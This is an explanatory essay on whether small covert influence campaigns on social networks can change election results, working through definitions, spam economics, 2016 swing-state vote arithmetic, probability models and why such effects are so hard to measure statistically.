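# Can small influence campaigns on social networks change democratic outcomes?

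## What is a small influence campaign, and what would it mean for one to change an outcome?

An influence campaign is a coordinated effort to change people's political views or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Campaigns on social networks usually use fake accounts, or real people who don't disclose that they are paid to post. Governments, political parties, businesses and hired contractors all run them. A small campaign reaches or persuades only a minority of a network's users. Russian operators posed as Americans online during the 2016 US presidential race, and researchers and governments have argued since then about whether a small campaign can change who wins an election, how many people vote, how divided citizens are or whether they accept the result.

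New campaigns still appear before most big elections. Less than two weeks before the November 2026 US midterms, Bond (2026) reported in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that Kremlin-backed groups were renewing tactics they had used to sow distrust in earlier votes. ABC News (2026) reported in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* that a long-running campaign linked to China was also active.

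### Where the line runs

Institutions define these campaigns to suit their own work. Meta needs a rule for removing accounts, so *Inauthentic Behavior*, its policy for Facebook and Instagram, bans "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning networks for which false identities are central and whose operators try to evade detection or pass as authentic. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), uses a broader term, "foreign information manipulation and interference", because it also deals with fake websites, forged letters and state media. EEAS's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021) defines this as mostly legal behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that threatens or could threaten political processes. Analysts can't observe intent directly, so they infer it from techniques that the same actor combines and repeats.

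Neither definition depends on whether the posts are true. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) judges a campaign by how open it is about its origins, how good its information is and what it asks people to do. A campaign must pass on all three, so one that spreads accurate information under a false name fails.

An influence campaign also differs from ordinary politics in that it hides who is behind it. Coordination alone doesn't distinguish the two, since parties routinely organise their supporters to post together, as the researcher Shannon McGregor points out in a quote in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*. This is why Facebook made fake accounts part of its definition. The wish to persuade doesn't distinguish them either, since every advertiser has it. But an influence campaign withholds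 the name of whoever paid for it, which political advertisements in the EU must now show on a label. The European Commission notes that the rules requiring this came into full application in October 2025.

The European Commission calls false or misleading content "disinformation" when someone spreads it to deceive or for gain, and "misinformation" when the person sharing it means no harm. The two mix in practice, since real users share a campaign's memes without knowing where they came from. Those users add to the campaign's reach but are not part of it. Some deceivers have no political aim. MediaWell's *Election Interference* (2019), a research review from the US Social Science Research Council, leaves out the young Macedonians who ran fake news sites in 2016 because they were after advertising revenue.

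Influence campaigns can be domestic or foreign. Good Morning America reported that by late 2022 Meta had broken up more than 200 influence networks in five years, and that two-thirds of them had targeted audiences in their own country. Research and official reports focus on foreign campaigns, so most of the evidence concerns the less common kind.

### Three meanings of "small"

People call a campaign small because it uses few accounts or little money, because it reaches few people, or because it changes few people. A campaign can be small by one of these measures and large by another. In October 2026 the security firm Alethea traced a burst of posts on X to Doppelgänger, an operation that it attributes to two Russian companies with state backing. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) reports that the burst began with a little over 50 fake personas, each of which posted once. More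 than 1,000 other fake accounts then pushed those posts into busy, unrelated conversations an estimated 150,000 times in three days. Few real users appear to have responded, and it is unknown how many people changed their minds.

Money is an equally poor guide to a campaign's size. Around the German election of 2017, Russia-based botnet operators quoted researchers who approached them €2,000 for 15,000 tweets and retweets, according to MediaWell. That is very little money for so many posts, and the price does not indicate who will read them.

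People confuse these meanings because outsiders who count accounts and posts still can't tell how many minds they changed. In its latest annual survey, EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025, involving 10,500 websites and social media channels, but it warns that this is a selective sample. Even a complete count would measure only activity, and SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) treats moving from describing that activity to measuring its effects as the unsolved part of the problem.

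Analysts have tried to estimate a campaign's effect by measuring its spread. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts campaigns into six categories. Category One stays within one community on one platform, Category Four reaches the mainstream media, and Category Six provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. The scale is useful for deciding which campaign deserves attention first, but it is a bad proxy for persuasion. A campaign that convinced nobody would be in Category Six if a government imposed sanctions over it, while one that won over thirty members of a local group would be in Category One. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* addresses the second problem, arguing that the scale misses campaigns whose fake personas build relationships and don't need a wide audience.

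### Which outcome?

Even if a campaign influenced some people, the evidence needed to show that it changed an outcome depends on which outcome is meant. The strongest claim is that it changed who won. Supporting that claim requires an estimate of how many votes moved, as well as the margin, which is the winner's lead over the runner-up. A voter who switches between those two candidates changes the margin by two votes, and a supporter of either who stays home changes it by one. The claim that a campaign changed vote shares is much weaker, because it could shift them slightly in every election for twenty years without changing who took office.

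Persuasion means using a message to change which candidate or policy a person supports. Mobilisation means getting people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, and demobilisation means keeping people from voting who otherwise would have. In some countries, including the United States, public records show who voted, so researchers can check each person's turnout. Because ballots are secret, researchers have to measure persuasion through surveys or vote totals for whole districts.

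MediaWell distinguishes negative advertising, which may discourage people from voting but seems to have little effect on turnout, from voter suppression, such as discriminatory laws or messages that trick people into trying to vote by text. A covert campaign can do either. Posts that call both candidates crooks are close to negative advertising, and there is no particular reason to expect them to work better than the open kind. A post that gives a false voting date is voter suppression, and it can lose a candidate a vote without changing anyone's opinion.

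Polarisation can rise and acceptance of the result can fall even if a campaign changes no votes. Surveys can track both by asking how warmly people feel towards each party and whether they trust the count. According to MediaWell, the people behind some campaigns may only want to cast doubt on the election. Official bodies can also reject a result, as Romania's constitutional court did in 2024 when it annulled the first round of a presidential election.

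### From a post to an outcome

For a post to change a result by persuasion, a whole series of things has to happen:

1. The platform shows the post to a user.
2. The user reads it.
3. The user changes a view because of it.
4. The new view lasts until voting day.
5. The user votes, in a place where the vote can affect the result.

The first step is exposure, meaning that the post appears in someone's feed. Most studies can measure only possible exposure, which means that a user followed an account that shared the post but may not have seen it.

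Any of the links can fail, and the losses multiply. Suppose a campaign puts posts into a million users' feeds. One user in ten reads them, which leaves 100,000 people. One reader in a hundred changes sides, which leaves 1,000, and half of those drift back by election day. Of the remaining 500, 400 vote, and 40 of those voters live in the one district where the race is close. Each of the 40 takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin there moves by 80 votes. These figures are made up, but they show how sensitive such estimates are to their assumptions. If the first three rates doubled, so that a fifth of users read the posts, a fiftieth of readers changed sides and nobody drifted back, the margin would move by 640 votes.

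A post giving a false voting date would skip the third and fourth links. This is one reason to treat demobilisation separately from persuasion when assessing the effect of a few posts.

### How an experiment measures one link

The best way to estimate a rate like "one reader in a hundred" is to run a randomised experiment. Suppose 2,000 volunteers in the invented country are split by coin toss into two groups of 1,000. One group reads the campaign's posts in favour of a candidate, and the other, the control group, reads posts about gardening. The next day, 520 of the campaign readers say they will vote for the candidate, compared with 500 of the gardening readers.

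The difference is 52% minus 50%, or two percentage points. It can also be reported as a 4% increase on 500, which sounds larger. The researchers want to know the counterfactual, which is how the campaign readers would have answered if they had never seen the posts. They can't observe that, so they use the control group's answers as an estimate. This is a fair comparison because a coin toss decided who saw the posts. Outside an experiment, people who see a lot of posts for a candidate often liked the candidate already. If researchers simply compared them with everyone else, they would credit the posts with opinions that people already held.

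A coin can still, by chance, put a few more supporters in one group than in the other. A confidence interval accounts for this. Here the 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to +6.4 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. The result is therefore compatible with the posts having no effect, backfiring slightly, or having an effect large enough that it could decide a close election. If ten times as many volunteers produced the same two-point difference, the interval would narrow to between 0.6 and 3.4 points and would no longer include zero.

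When an outcome is a rating rather than a percentage, researchers can compare a change with the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely the ratings spread. If the volunteers also rate the candidate from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 20, a rise of two in the average rating is a tenth of a standard deviation. So is a rise of 0.1 on a five-point scale whose standard deviation is 1. Researchers can therefore use standard deviations to compare results from studies with different questionnaires.

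Much of a persuasive effect can fade within weeks. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about chatbots, but one group in its experiment watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Immediately afterwards, support for the policy was about 13 percentage points higher in this group than among people who had watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later, the gap was about 5 points.

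The participants also had to watch. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of such an effect would survive in a real YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. They used the lowest estimate, partly because earlier field research had found little persuasion in real campaigns, and calculated a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points. At that rate, a month of advertising to 42 million viewers would yield 21,000 votes, compared with 294,000 using the median estimate. Both totals are generous because they count everyone who changed their mind about tuition as a vote won, and people often disagree with their candidate about something.

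### The disagreement

Those who take small campaigns seriously point out that some elections are decided by very few votes and that messages cost almost nothing to send. An operator, like a spammer, can fail to persuade almost everyone and still succeed. In her foreword to the 2026 EEAS survey, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, counts state-sponsored efforts to shape "ultimately the way we vote" among the greatest threats in this field. The survey found that AI tools were used in one in four incidents.

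Sceptics answer that voters hear political messages constantly and that hardly any of those messages influence them. The Future of Free Speech (2025), an advocacy group, told the European Commission that academic research does not support the level of alarm among policymakers and the media. But there is little research. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) drew on a review of 82 studies that compared exposed people with unexposed ones. Only 21 dealt with social media, and only one tested a foreign government's attempt to use it to sway voters in a democratic election. That study found no effect. Other studies in the review did find effects, including signs that years of foreign-backed television had shifted votes in Ukraine and Taiwan. No study followed exposure over the weeks or months that an election campaign lasts.

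Both sides could accept the same arithmetic but disagree about the inputs. If every voter saw a message with the 0.05-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, and every convert switched from the leader to the runner-up, the margin would move by 0.1 points. With the median expert's discount, it would move by 1.4 points, enough to reverse many more elections. A small campaign reaches far fewer voters. If it reached one in ten, the margin would move by 0.01 points under the first assumption and 0.14 under the second.

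## Why might a few persuaded voters be enough?

A campaign can fail with nearly everyone and still succeed, as spam does. A spammer writes to millions of strangers. Almost all of them delete the message or never see it, but the few who buy something pay for the whole mailing. Perhaps a troll farm, an organisation that pays people to post under false names, also needs to persuade only a few voters.

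### What spam earns

In spring 2008 a team of computer scientists measured how few buyers a spammer needs. They infiltrated Storm, a network of computers that criminals had infected with malware and used to send spam. Some of the team's own machines relayed instructions to the infected computers, so the team could change the links in emails that Storm was going to send anyway. The new links led to a harmless copy of the online pharmacy that the emails advertised. Anyone who tried to check out got an error page, so the study's "sales" were attempted purchases.

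Over 26 days the team tracked about 350 million pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them. The shop had 10,522 visits from real users, 28 of whom tried to buy something, nearly always a "male-enhancement" product. That is one attempted purchase for every 12 million emails. The attempted orders totaled $2,731.88.

Whether this is a good return depends on the cost of sending. Each million emails brought in a little under $8. Spammers for hire reportedly charged a little under $80 per million, so a pharmacy that hired one would have lost most of what it paid. But the researchers suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves. The operators used hijacked computers, so another million emails cost them almost nothing, and almost any response rate would have been profitable. The researchers roughly extrapolated that the whole network could have sold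 about $3.5 million worth of drugs a year.

Influence campaigns are also cheap by government standards. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm that targeted the 2016 US election, had a monthly budget of $1.25 million, according to Lawfare. One B-21 bomber costs more than $550 million, which would have funded the agency for over 36 years. AI models can now write the posts for very little money.

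The low cost explains why someone would try an influence campaign, but it isn't evidence that the campaign works. The researchers took Storm's persistence as a sign that its spam was profitable, which is reasonable because its operators depended on sales for their income. But a troll farm is funded by a sponsor, so it can post for years without changing a single vote, as long as the sponsor keeps paying.

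### From buyers to voters

Brookings' *How the Electoral College increases disinformation risks* (2024) argues that people who spread false news don't need to persuade most Americans, only a tiny number in states such as Michigan and Wisconsin. In Scientific American's *Psychological Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, the psychologist Sander van der Linden cites the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum as cases where small effects matter a great deal.

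How many voters a campaign needs follows from a short formula:

**change in margin = (people reached × share who switch × 2) + net change from turnout**

The people reached must be people who vote in the contest. The share who switch is net of anyone the campaign drives to the other side. Each switch moves the margin by two votes. The turnout term adds one vote for each supporter the campaign brings out and each opponent it keeps at home, and subtracts one for each opponent it provokes into voting. Suppose a campaign reaches 500,000 voters and switches 0.2% of them, or 1,000 people. It also keeps 300 opponents at home but provokes 100 others into voting. The margin moves by 2,200 votes, with 2,000 from switching and 200 from turnout.

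The usual example is the 2016 presidential election. Hillary Clinton won more votes nationally, but the Electoral College chooses the president, and nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate with the most votes there. Donald Trump's majority in the Electoral College depended on three states that he won narrowly. The figures below are calculated from the vote counts in the Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017).

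| State | Votes cast | Trump's margin | Switchers needed | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 6,165,478 | 44,292 | 22,147 | 0.36% |
| Michigan | 4,799,284 | 10,704 | 5,353 | 0.11% |
| Wisconsin | 2,976,150 | 22,748 | 11,375 | 0.38% |
| All three | 13,940,912 | 77,744 | 38,875 | 0.28% |

"Switchers needed" is the smallest number of Trump voters who would have had to vote for Clinton instead for her to win the state. Landsman also arrives at 38,875 in *Magic Numbers*, an analysis for the electoral reform group FairVote. Clinton needed all three states. With them, she would have won by 278 electors to 260, the Washington Examiner reported in *The Election Came Down to 77,744 Votes in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, and Michigan*. If Trump had lost only two of them, he would still have had at least the 270 electors he needed, provided electors voted as pledged.

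(Brexit is a much weaker example. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, so reversing it would have taken about 1.9% of voters, nearly seven times the share in the three American states.)

A campaign that reached every voter in those states had to switch 0.28% of them, while one that reached a tenth of them had to switch 2.8% of the people it reached. Under the lower of the two assumptions taken earlier from the experiment with the college tuition video, a message moves 0.05% of the people it reaches. Reaching everybody would then have produced about 7,000 switchers, less than a fifth of the number needed. Under the higher assumption, the median expert's estimate of 0.7%, it would have produced about 98,000, which is more than enough. But if the campaign reached only one voter in ten, even the higher estimate yields fewer than 10,000.

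Changing a result through turnout takes more people than persuading voters to switch sides, because each person who stays at home moves the margin by only one vote. A campaign that worked purely by keeping Trump supporters at home would have had to discourage almost 78,000 of them. Moving a voter from a major candidate to a minor one also shifts the margin by one vote, and Brookings considers this approach especially promising in winner-take-all states. In 2016 the Green candidate, Jill Stein, received more votes than Trump's margin in each of the three states, including 51,463 in Michigan. That doesn't show that Clinton would have won without her, because nobody knows how many of Stein's voters would otherwise have backed Clinton and how many would have stayed at home.

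### Where votes differ from sales

"A few" means something very different for a spammer than for an election campaign. If one email to each of the 13.9 million voters in the three states had worked as well as Storm's pharmacy spam, it would have converted about one person. The necessary rate, 0.28%, is about 35,000 times higher. It is much closer to the rate among people who had already clicked through to the pharmacy, where 28 of 10,522 visitors, or 0.27%, tried to buy. The Storm team warned against applying its rates to anything else, and buying pills isn't much like voting, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Still, a campaign that persuaded voters at the spam's overall rate would have no chance of changing a presidential election.

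An influence campaign can lose votes as well as win them, unlike a spammer, who keeps every sale. A campaign that wins over 1,000 people and repels 900 has a net gain of only 100 votes. A small gain can also be easily undone, as in the 1916 US presidential election. According to Landsman, Charles Evans Hughes would have beaten Woodrow Wilson if 1,888 voters in California had switched sides, but 185 voters switching the other way in Minnesota would then have reversed that result.

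Opponents campaign too, usually with far more money than a troll farm has. Lawfare's *The Limited Room for Russian Troll Influence in 2016* cites the prevailing view among political scientists that campaigns have fairly little effect on results because they largely cancel each other out. It adds that a careful observer could have predicted most Americans' votes at the start of 2016, which left few people to persuade. It therefore argues that Russian trolls are unlikely to have swayed even thousands of voters.

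The argument that campaigns cancel out holds only if they are equally strong. A small extra push on one side still counts unless somebody answers it, and a covert campaign may go unanswered because the other side hasn't noticed it. Brookings raises this worry about messages that only a narrow group of swing voters see. The point about fixed loyalties is harder to rebut. *Troll Farms* (Denter and Ginzburg, 2024) models a covert sender who mixes fake messages with no real information into the genuine information that voters receive. Voters who oppose the sender's candidate get favourable fakes, while supporters get unfavourable ones that make real bad news about the candidate harder to tell from noise. In the model, the sender has more power when voters' genuine information is more accurate, because the fakes are then more credible, and less power when the electorate is more polarised.

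Deception can even lose votes for the side it is meant to help. *How fake news can turn against its spreader* (2025) models a voter who follows two news sources that share some of the same errors. If one source is much less informative than the other, the voter does best to use the weaker source mainly to estimate the shared error, and to subtract that error from the stronger source. If the weaker source leans right and someone secretly adds false stories that favour the right, a voter who doesn't suspect this mistakes the extra support for shared error, corrects for it and becomes less likely to vote for the right. The effect depends on the demanding assumption that the voter weighs evidence in the statistically ideal way, and it doesn't occur in people who follow only the right-leaning source.

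An influence campaign also has to switch enough votes to change the result, whereas spammers earn money from each sale. If Storm had made 14 sales instead of 28, its operators would have earned half as much. If a campaign had produced only half of the 38,875 switchers needed to change the result, Trump would still have been president. He would also have won if the campaign had flipped Pennsylvania and Michigan but fallen ten votes short in Wisconsin.

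The figure of 38,875 also assumes perfect targeting. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) distinguishes this kind of minimum, the fewest voters who would have to change their votes to change the result, from a measure of how quickly the winner's chances fall as votes change at random. An operator's targeting lies somewhere between perfect and random, because it is easy to work out after an election which three states mattered and how many votes each required, but an operator has to choose in advance. The next table shows the total if the same share of voters switches everywhere the campaign is active. That share has to be at least 0.38% to flip Wisconsin.

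| Where the campaign is active | Switchers needed |
|---|---|
| The three states, with exactly the right number in each | 38,875 |
| The three states, evenly | about 53,000 |
| The ten states that finished within four points, evenly | about 139,000 |
| The whole country, evenly | about 522,000 |

Even the list of the ten closest states relies on hindsight, because it comes from the FEC's state margins. An operator who had a good sense of the map but didn't know the final count would have needed to persuade three or four times the famous number of voters, or thirteen times that number if they posted to Americans in general. Spammers don't have this problem because a pharmacy can take orders from anywhere.

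### The chance of changing the winner

Nobody knows the margin of an election beforehand, so it makes more sense to ask how likely a campaign is to change the winner than how many votes it would take. *Modelling election dynamics and the impact of disinformation* (2019) derives a candidate's probability of winning and then calculates how false information changes it.

A simpler version needs only a bell curve. Take a two-candidate race that forecasters expect to end in a tie, and suppose that the final margin follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The leader then finishes less than 5 points ahead about two-thirds of the time. A campaign adds 0.1 points to candidate A's side of the margin. This changes the winner only if A would otherwise have lost by less than 0.1 points. For small shifts, the chance of that is

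**chance ≈ shift ÷ (2.5 × standard deviation)**

where 2.5 is the square root of 2π, rounded. Here it is 0.1 ÷ 12.5, or 0.8%. The campaign changes the winner about once in 125 elections, and in the other 124 the same candidate would have won anyway.

The four shifts worked out earlier from the tuition experiment give very different chances:

| Effect per person reached | Voters reached | Shift in margin | Chance of changing the winner |
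|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | one in ten | 0.01 points | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250 |
| 0.05 points | all | 0.1 points | 0.8%, or 1 in 125 |
| 0.7 points | one in ten | 0.14 points | 1.1%, or 1 in 90 |
| 0.7 points | all | 1.4 points | 11%, or 1 in 9 |

The bottom row assumes that a campaign reaches the entire electorate, which no small campaign does. For campaigns that reach one voter in ten, the chance is about 1% or far less, depending on how well a message works on those who see it.

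Close elections may be rarer than this model assumes. It implies that about 16% of elections finish within one point. Geruso, Spears and Talesara find that one-eighth of US presidential elections had a national popular-vote margin that small, which would lower the chance that a 0.1-point shift changes the outcome to about 0.6%. *Disinformation threatens global elections* (van der Linden, McIntyre and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites as a reason for concern that nearly a quarter of elections have margins under 3%, but a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 puts 45% in that range. If their figure is right, the chance is nearer 0.4%. The chance also falls when one candidate is ahead. For a candidate whom forecasters expect to lose by 5 points, a 0.1-point shift changes the outcome about 0.5% of the time, and for one 10 points behind, about 0.1%.

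All these odds apply before the result is known. Afterwards, we can compare a campaign's effect with the winner's lead. A campaign with an effect of 0.1 points decided the election if it helped the winner and the winner led by 0.05 points, but not if the winner led by three points. Most elections are like the three-point case, so even a generous upper limit on a campaign's effect is enough to show that it didn't decide the result. In the rare close elections, the answer depends on the exact size of the effect, which nobody can observe directly.

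Even if a campaign has only a small chance of changing the winner of any one election, those chances add up over many elections. If campaigns shifted the margin by 0.1 points in each of 100 evenly matched and unrelated elections, the chance that they changed at least one winner would be about 55%. With a shift of 0.01 points, the same chance would take about 1,000 elections. So one can consistently believe that small campaigns have probably changed, or will change, the winner of some election, and that any particular accusation that they did so is probably wrong.

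The comparison with spam is strongest from the sponsor's point of view. Running the Internet Research Agency for a year at $1.25 million a month costs $15 million. If that gave a 0.8% chance of changing who becomes president, it would be worth the money to any government that valued the change at more than roughly $1.9 billion, the price of three to four B-21 bombers. The campaign would be a sensible bet for such a government even if it nearly always failed, as spam could be for Storm's operators. The uncertain part is the 0.8%, which assumes that the money moves the national margin by 0.1 points.

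### How electoral systems change the odds

Small numbers of ballots decide American presidential elections unusually often. In *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College*, Geruso and Spears (2020) used statistical models to estimate how often, some based on polls and others on voting records going back to 1836. They put the chance that 7,500 ballots or fewer in a single state decide the presidency at more than 1 in 40. For 75,000 ballots the chance is about 1 in 6, rising to 1 in 4 if those ballots can be spread over two or three states. Results this narrow are ten to a hundred times more likely than under any comparable popular vote.

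They also show that splitting an election into states doesn't automatically cause this, although many legal scholars have assumed it does. Either system can produce the closer results, depending on how each party's voters are spread across the country, but the Electoral College has done so throughout American history.

A campaign can change the result only in close races that its candidate would otherwise lose, which are about half of them if neither party has an advantage. A campaign that could shift the margin by 75,000 votes, exactly where they were needed, would therefore change who became president in about one election in eight. Under a national popular vote with about 150 million voters, the same 75,000 votes would be 0.05 percentage points, and under the bell-curve model they would change the winner in about one election in 250.

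In 2016, Clinton led the national vote by about 2.9 million, so Trump would have needed more than 1.4 million switchers to overtake her under a popular vote, while 38,875 would have been enough to beat him in the Electoral College. Brookings concludes that disinformation would probably pose little risk if Americans elected their president directly, and that voters elsewhere who resented a false story aimed at Arizona could offset its effect by voting. This conclusion goes a little too far, because national votes can also be close. In 1960, John F. Kennedy beat Richard Nixon by fewer than 115,000 votes nationwide, and about 57,000 switchers would have reversed that lead.

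The Electoral College mostly helps influence campaigns that can target voters in particular states. A troll farm that can find persuadable voters in Wisconsin could gain a lot from the system, while one that posts to Americans at large gains little. A campaign that shifts every state's margin by 0.1 percentage points changes who wins the presidency only if the decisive state would otherwise have finished within 0.1 points of a tie. The margin in that state is about as hard to predict, in percentage points, as the national margin, so the chance of this stays somewhere near 0.8%.

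Under proportional representation, a small shift in votes is more likely to have some effect than in a winner-take-all election, but the effect is usually smaller. In a parliament of 100 seats that two parties share in proportion to their votes, a shift of 0.1 points in the margin would move one seat about one time in twenty, far more often than it would change who becomes president. But that seat would change who governs only if the majority depended on it.

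## Why is it so hard to measure whether a campaign changed a result?

When the winner's lead is small, researchers need to know a campaign's effect to within a fraction of a percentage point. Some obstacles bias the estimate, and a larger sample doesn't remove that bias. Even an unbiased study can be far too small to distinguish the campaign's effect from chance.

### The election that didn't happen

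In *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study how authorities might respond to controversies on the Chinese social network Weibo, but they separate three questions that people also confuse when they argue about elections. For an influence campaign, these are whether people who saw it voted differently from people who didn't, whether showing it to a whole population would change the average vote, and whether one particular election would have gone differently without it. Ordinary records can answer the first question, and a randomised experiment can answer the second. No data can directly answer the third, because each election happens only once, either with the campaign or without it.

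Anyone trying to estimate whether a campaign changed a result has to take an average effect from an experiment, multiply it by the number of people the campaign reached, and subtract the product from the real result. This works perfectly in Ren and colleagues' simplest model, because an intervention has the same effect every time. That is not necessarily true in elections. The effect of a three-minute video about college tuition may be a poor predictor of the effect of a month of anonymous posts about a candidate's honesty.

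### Campaigns choose their audience

People who see a campaign's posts often agree with it already, because operators target them and users choose which accounts to follow. Comparing them with everyone else therefore mixes two things:

**measured gap = effect of the campaign + gap that existed anyway**

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with official announcements, which governments tend to issue when public attention is near its peak. Attention then falls, as it would have anyway, but the announcement appears to have caused the decline.

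People who see a campaign's posts often already differ politically from people who don't, and that difference can be much larger than the effect of the posts. If 70% of a campaign's followers vote for its candidate, compared with 50% of everyone else, the posts might account for only 0.1 points of the 20-point gap. Researchers can adjust for age, party and past votes, but even if they removed 99% of the pre-existing difference, about 0.2 points would remain, twice the effect of the posts. The bias can also run the other way. If a campaign tries to discourage its opponents from voting, the people who see its posts will mostly be opponents, and a simple comparison will make the posts look as if they backfired.

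Advertisers have the same problem. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, imagine an advertisement that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra sale, so it breaks even if it converts one viewer in 6,000. They calculate that if the advertiser targets people who were already 10% likelier to buy, the existing difference between those people and everyone else is 600 times as large as the ad's effect. That figure is right only if "10%" means ten percentage points. If the targeted people had a 1.1% chance of buying and everyone else had a 1% chance, the difference would be about six times the effect, which is still enough to ruin the estimate.

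Votes are easier to predict than purchases because most people stick with a party. Adjustment should therefore remove more of the pre-existing gap in a study of voters, but it would have to remove nearly all of it.

### From the feed to the ballot

Most studies measure only whether users could have seen a campaign's posts. Lewis and Rao point out that even advertisers, who have exact records of which ads a website delivered, don't know whether anyone noticed them. Including users who didn't read the posts reduces the average effect that a study measures. If one in ten supposedly exposed users read the posts, the average effect in the group is a tenth of the effect on readers. A study then needs a hundred times as many people to detect it, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

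Experiments can also underestimate a campaign's effect because users who saw its posts may influence users in the control group who didn't, which is known as spillover. Suppose the posts move the exposed group by 0.1 points and, through conversations, move the control group by 0.04. The experiment reports an effect of 0.06, even though spillover increased the campaign's total effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns to see the posts or not. But neighbours tend to vote alike, so a thousand voters in one town provide less information than a thousand scattered across the country, and the study needs even more voters.

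Ballots are secret, so researchers use surveys instead, but some respondents misremember, lie or change their minds after the interview. Random mistakes shrink the measured effect only slightly. If 5% of respondents in a two-candidate race named the wrong candidate, an effect of 0.1 percentage points would be measured as 0.09. Errors caused by the campaign itself are more serious. If its posts make one respondent in a thousand willing to admit to a choice they had already made, the measured effect would be 0.1 points even though no votes changed.

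### How many people a study needs

In an experiment with none of these problems, a platform would show a campaign's posts to a random half of the participants, hide them from the rest and learn how everybody voted. If the posts raised the candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 50.1%, the margin would move by 0.2 points.

Even if the posts did nothing, the two groups would differ slightly by chance. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is the square root of 2 × 0.25 ÷ n, where n is the number of people in each group and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that splits evenly (0.5 × 0.5). By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. To meet that standard, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors.

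A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only about half the time, because chance lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. Researchers usually want 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For that, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives:

**n = 2 × 2.8² × 0.25 ÷ effect²**

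Detecting an effect of 0.001 requires 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.000001, or about 3.9 million, people in each group, for a total of 7.8 million. Detecting an effect half that size requires four times as many people.

| Effect on vote share | An example of an effect this size | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | The invented experiment with 2,000 volunteers | 9,800 |
| 0.7 points | The tuition video, with the median expert's discount | 80,000 |
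| 0.28 points | The switch Clinton needed across three states in 2016 | 500,000 |
| 0.1 points | The ideal experiment above | 3.9 million |
| 0.05 points | The tuition video, with the harshest discount | 15.7 million |

An effect large enough to decide a close election can be too small for almost any study to detect. To win Michigan, Clinton needed 0.11% of voters to switch to her. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a switch that small would need about 6.3 million people, but only 4.8 million voted in the state.

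A smaller study would probably miss the effect, and it could produce a misleading estimate. With 10,000 people in each group, an experiment has only about a 5% chance of finding a significant result when the true effect is 0.1 points, hardly more than if the effect were zero. A significant estimate would have to be at least 1.4 points in either direction, 14 times the size of the true effect, and about a third of such estimates would point in the wrong direction. Lewis and Rao warn about the same exaggeration in weak tests of advertising. So a striking result from a small experiment deserves suspicion, especially if journals are less likely to publish null results from similar experiments.

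Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by asking about voting plans beforehand. If the answers account for 80% of the variation in votes, they need 80% fewer people, or about 780,000 in each group. Little-known candidates are also easier to study, because votes for a candidate with 1% support vary much less than votes in an even race. For such a candidate, about 155,000 people in each group are enough to detect a gain of 0.1 points.

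Knowing whom the campaign affects would also help. An average of 0.1 points could mean that the posts move 1% of voters by ten points and have no effect on the rest. If researchers could identify those voters in advance, they would need only about 400 of them in each group. If they search for them afterwards, they risk mistaking chance for an effect, because twenty independent tests on subgroups the campaign didn't affect have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result.

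### The advertisers' version of the problem

Companies struggle to tell whether their advertising works, even though they spend far more on persuasion than troll farms do and can count their sales. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 online experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on ads. The experimenters chose at random who would see the ads and tracked what individual customers bought.

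"The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising" uses the median figures for the retailers in its data to construct a representative campaign. The campaign costs 14 cents per person. With a profit margin of 50%, it has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales are $7 per person, but most people buy nothing while a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. The 35-cent increase is therefore only 0.0047 standard deviations. An experiment on 2 million people would detect it about 95% of the time. An experiment on 200,000 would miss it 74% of the time, even though the campaign is profitable.

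Telling a 15% return from a 5% loss takes even more data, typically at least hundreds of millions of person-weeks (one customer observed for one week). In the published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide could include both a 50% loss and a 50% profit.

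Effects on voting are harder to measure. A yes-or-no outcome that splits evenly has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 points is 0.002 standard deviations. That is less than half the effect in the retailers' case, so a study needs more than five times as many people to have the same statistical power. Researchers also can't rerun an election to collect more data, whereas an advertiser can repeat an experiment the next month and combine the results.

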